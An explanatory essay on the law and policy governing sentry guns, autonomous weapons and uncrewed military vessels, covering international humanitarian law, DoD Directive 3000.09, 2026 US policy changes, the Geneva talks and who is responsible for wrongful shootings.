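Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. If an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. A sentry gun operator therefore needs more evidence to fire than a warm shape moving towards a fence, because farmers and smugglers also cross fences. The soldier who reported 12 people running at the Gaza fence during rocket fire on 7 October 2023 had much better grounds to treat them as fighters.

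Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target can still be illegal if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The corvette Merkury was a military target, but before sending explosive boats into Benghazi, Ukraine's planners had to consider who might be working on the quay and whether the ship's missiles might explode. The legal test is what they could reasonably have expected, so the Libyan deaths do not by themselves prove that the attack was disproportionate. There is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against the military value of a ship, which makes this judgement very hard to hand over to software. Whether Ukraine could lawfully attack in a Libyan port is a separate question.

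Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. For example, someone could check a wood with a drone before a Wolly 40 turret fires grenades across it. The duty to call off the attack continues while the turret is firing, so an operator who cannot see the wood or control the turret cannot meet that duty. Remote control arguably raises the standard for precautions, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances and an operator in a bunker often has time to check again.

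Nobody may attack a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to fight, as long as that person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. When Russian soldiers held up their cardboard sign, the operators were legally required to stop the explosive vehicle heading for the dugout, even though it could not take prisoners. If its link had failed and it had driven on, the operators would probably have committed no crime. A commander who had set it to keep going if it lost contact, knowing that the men inside might surrender, would be harder to excuse.

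The protocol also requires states to review each new weapon and decide whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The two most important general prohibitions are on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on indiscriminate attacks. The Bullfrog's machine gun would easily pass a review of its bullets alone, but its software is new. A review that assumed the targets were drones would reveal little about how well the gun tells people apart. An army that later wants to use it against people should repeat the review with realistic figures for false alerts. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely check whether they carried them out.

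### Policing a border in peacetime

On a border where there is no armed conflict, guards must follow human rights law, which permits much less force than the law of war. The United Nations' 1990 principles on police firearms allow officers to shoot people mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are not enough. Officers may shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

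In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is walking away, because that person belongs to the opposing force and can return to fight. A smuggler who walks away from a border guard has broken a law, but the state can arrest the smuggler later, so the guard's use of lethal force has to depend on what the person is doing at that moment. A guard who operates a robot remotely also loses a common justification for shooting, self-defence, because an attack on the robot does not endanger its operator. The operator would need to be protecting someone else.

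The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes rules for the agency, which has tested four-legged robots on the border with Mexico. The rules would cover any mobile surveillance device, including quadcopters and self-driving cars, whether an officer or software controls it. Devices could not shoot, spray or strike anyone, stop a vehicle, make an arrest or threaten to make one, and they would have to stay at least two feet (60 centimetres) from people. They could drop packages of water or medical supplies, or connect someone to an officer.

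The proposal cites an American Civil Liberties Union finding about migrants who died between 2010 and 2021 in cases involving an on-duty agent. In 22 per cent of these deaths, medical distress had begun before the agent arrived, so a robot that found people earlier might have saved some of these migrants. Another 44 per cent resulted directly from a chase by vehicle or on foot.

A complete ban on force is easy to enforce because nobody has to establish whether the officer or the software chose the target. It would stop an officer from using a robot to protect a migrant from an armed attacker, but this is probably rare, and officers could still intervene in person. Two feet seems too close for a quadcopter with spinning propellers. The proposal covers only mobile devices, so a gun on a tower would need a separate rule.

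The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies only to the Department of Defense, so it does not fill this gap. In 2023, the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in border control or policing.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued the current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular tank formation, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. If an operator has seen infantry in a wood and orders a turret to fire at them, the turret is semi-autonomous. A turret that waits and fires at whoever enters the wood later is an autonomous weapon, because the operator has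 selected only a kind of target.

The design of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but that it may then operate without a human in the loop. A commander who understood how an autonomous sentry gun would behave in a particular sector could therefore satisfy the requirement by deciding to switch it on.

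The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping such ambiguities when it revised the directive. Some flexibility makes sense, since a missile interceptor and a gun at a checkpoint need different rules. But without a definition, outsiders have no test for showing that a particular gun fails to comply.

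A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. An approval that expires after a minute would fit this requirement. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and check after software changes that the safety features still work. Someone must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require new tests, such as a move from a closed military base to a busy road.

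The 2012 version of the directive had a separate rule that barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, because a weapon designed to select targets after losing contact would not meet it.

### Senior review and its exemptions

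Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The officials check the design, the test plans or results, the training and the legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

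Four kinds of weapon are exempt from it. In the table, "materiel" means military equipment as opposed to people.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode intended for autonomous use | A Bullfrog that always needs approval to fire |
| Defence of a staffed base or crewed vehicle or ship | An operator supervises, the targets are materiel, and the attack is urgent or overwhelming | A gun that shoots down drones over an air base |
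| Defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | An operator supervises and the targets are materiel | A gun on an uncrewed ship that fires at explosive boats |
| Weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | The targets are materiel | A jammer that disables a drone |

The first exemption would not cover a Super aEgis II with all three control modes. If the American military bought one, it would need senior approval even if commanders promised to keep the gun in the human-in-the-loop mode. This rule is sensible because changing a setting takes much less time than designing a weapon.

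The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels in 2023. Unlike the exemption for crewed ones, it does not require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. An uncrewed ship needs some way to stop an explosive boat, and an operator may have only minutes to respond. But an autonomous gun on an uncrewed ship protects equipment rather than sailors, and a mistake could still kill the crew of a fishing boat. The exemption does not cover a gun that selects people climbing aboard, but the text is less clear about one that selects a speedboat with people in it.

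The ship's operator must also be able to intervene. A ship with its radios off has no supervisor, so it would lose the exemption if its gun could still select targets. Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not cover mines or manually guided munitions, and the latter probably include an explosive boat that an operator steers all the way to its target.

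Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Changes in 2026

American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

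A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require it, and "critical" leaves room for exceptions.

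The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the requirement for appropriate human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could not then remove the requirement by revising the directive, but the law would keep the directive's vague wording.

CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that chooses targets and commands other weapons. Suppose a program in a control room chooses which people a row of guns will shoot. The guns only carry out its commands, but no person has selected the targets. It would be odd to exempt this system just because the software is in a different building from the guns.

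### British and Chinese policy

Britain's defence ministry said in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In some cases, people can meet this requirement by setting limits beforehand instead of watching each attack. The British standard may therefore be close to the American one in practice, although Britain uses firmer language about full autonomy.

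In 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics, including having no human control throughout the task and being impossible to stop once started. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would not cover a sentry gun that can be switched off, even if it selected its own targets. China could then support the ban and still develop most of the autonomous weapons that worry other governments.

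### Is an uncrewed vessel a warship?

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

Lawyers who think an uncrewed vessel can qualify as a warship note that the definition does not require the officer and crew to be aboard, so an officer can command the ship and sailors can steer it from shore. The definition is also meant to make somebody answerable for the ship's weapons, and a navy can discipline an officer in a control room as easily as one on the bridge.

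Others reply that when governments wrote "manned by a crew" in 1982, they meant people on board. Software may also steer a vessel for days while one person watches several screens, and it is hard to call that person the crew of each vessel. The case for warship status seems reasonable when a named officer commands the vessel and a team controls it continuously. It is weaker for a vessel in radio silence. It may also be weaker for the Sea Baby, because a security service operates it, not the navy.

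A government vessel can have immunity without being a warship. Other states may not board or seize a warship in peacetime, and the convention gives similar protection to other ships that a government uses only for non-commercial purposes. The US Navy claims this protection for its uncrewed craft. However, the convention does not define "ship", so a state can still argue that a small floating sensor is not one. Iran lifted two Saildrones out of the Red Sea in 2022 and said it had done so to prevent accidents.

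Warship status matters more for the right to attack. Traditionally, only warships may attack enemy vessels or stop and search merchant ships in wartime, a rule that developed as states outlawed private warships. A Magura does not need warship status if lawyers treat it as a weapon, like a torpedo, that a state's forces launch from elsewhere. That argument is less convincing for a 55-metre ship that fires missiles and returns to port.

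In wartime, an enemy may capture or sink an uncrewed military vessel whether or not it is a warship. For peacetime patrols against pirates, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives other government ships the same powers as warships if they are clearly marked and authorised. A navy could avoid most disputes by naming a commissioned officer for each vessel, marking it clearly and recording who was in control.

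### The Geneva talks

Early in the debate about autonomous weapons, in 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic called for a ban. They cited sentry guns as a sign that armies would come to rely on more autonomous weapons, according to SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Many now favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the rest.

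On 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to hold further talks to develop rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations and wanted to finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

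ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have good reason to worry, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and any state that opposed a treaty in November can block the text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the resulting treaty would not bind states that refused to join.

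Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons under human supervision, with limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate. These rules would ban a sentry gun that shoots people by itself but could permit a system that shoots down missiles.

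Most of these proposals concern only autonomous weapons, so they would reach some of the machines on land and at sea and miss others.

| Machine | What a person selects | Would the rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II in its on-the-loop mode | Nothing after switching it on | Yes |
| The same gun in its in-the-loop mode | Each target | Probably not |
| Wolly 40, if it waits for movement in a wood | An area | Probably |
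| Missile protection system on a UGV | Nothing after switching it on | Yes, but probably with limits instead of a ban |
| Magura or explosive UGV steered by camera | The target | No |
| Israeli crane guns in Gaza | Each target, if soldiers operate them remotely | No |

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover remotely operated guns, such as the crane-mounted guns whose users have been accused of shooting children by a United Nations agency and people in Gaza. That is a serious omission if the aim is to protect civilians. The existing rules on distinction and precautions already apply to these guns, so the remedy is to investigate the shootings and enforce those rules. Replacing the operators with software would make it even harder to find out who was at fault, and a new treaty could still stop armies from doing so.

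### Who answers for a wrongful shot

In 2019 the governments in the Geneva talks agreed that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines, according to SIPRI. Under this agreement, an army cannot blame the software if a sentry gun labels a farmer "hostile", the operator approves the shot after five seconds, and the farmer dies. The agreement does not settle which person is responsible for the death.

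An operator who knowingly shoots a civilian commits a war crime. An honest mistake, even a terrible one, is usually not a crime, though the army can discipline an operator who ignored what the camera showed. It is harder to blame an operator who had five seconds to decide, a blurred image and three other guns to watch.

Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders they give, and for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But if the operator made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. The commander may still have been negligent, for example by putting the gun beside a farm track or giving one operator too many screens to watch. According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would be responsible if a drone swarm then unlawfully attacked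 scattered tanks from it.

The farmer's family might sue the maker, especially if it had hidden a high rate of false alerts. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors if their product met a reasonably precise specification that the government had approved and they warned the government about dangers they knew of. Trump's June memorandum is meant to stop companies from disabling or substantially changing military AI without the government's approval. This protects troops from losing a weapon mid-battle, but it means a maker that discovers a fault cannot withdraw the gun on its own. If the Pentagon keeps using the gun after a warning, it should bear most of the blame.

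The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and it owes compensation. Victims may struggle to obtain it, because one country's courts usually cannot hear claims against another country for what its forces did in war. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States took until 1996 to agree to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It did not admit legal liability, and the navy did not punish the captain.

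An army could make responsibility for a sentry gun clearer by deciding, before switching it on, who approves its sector, who sets its alert threshold and who may override its safeguards. The international code for autonomous civilian ships similarly makes one human master responsible at any time. Making one person responsible is fair only if that person can refuse to use the gun when the camera is poor or the operator has too many screens to watch.
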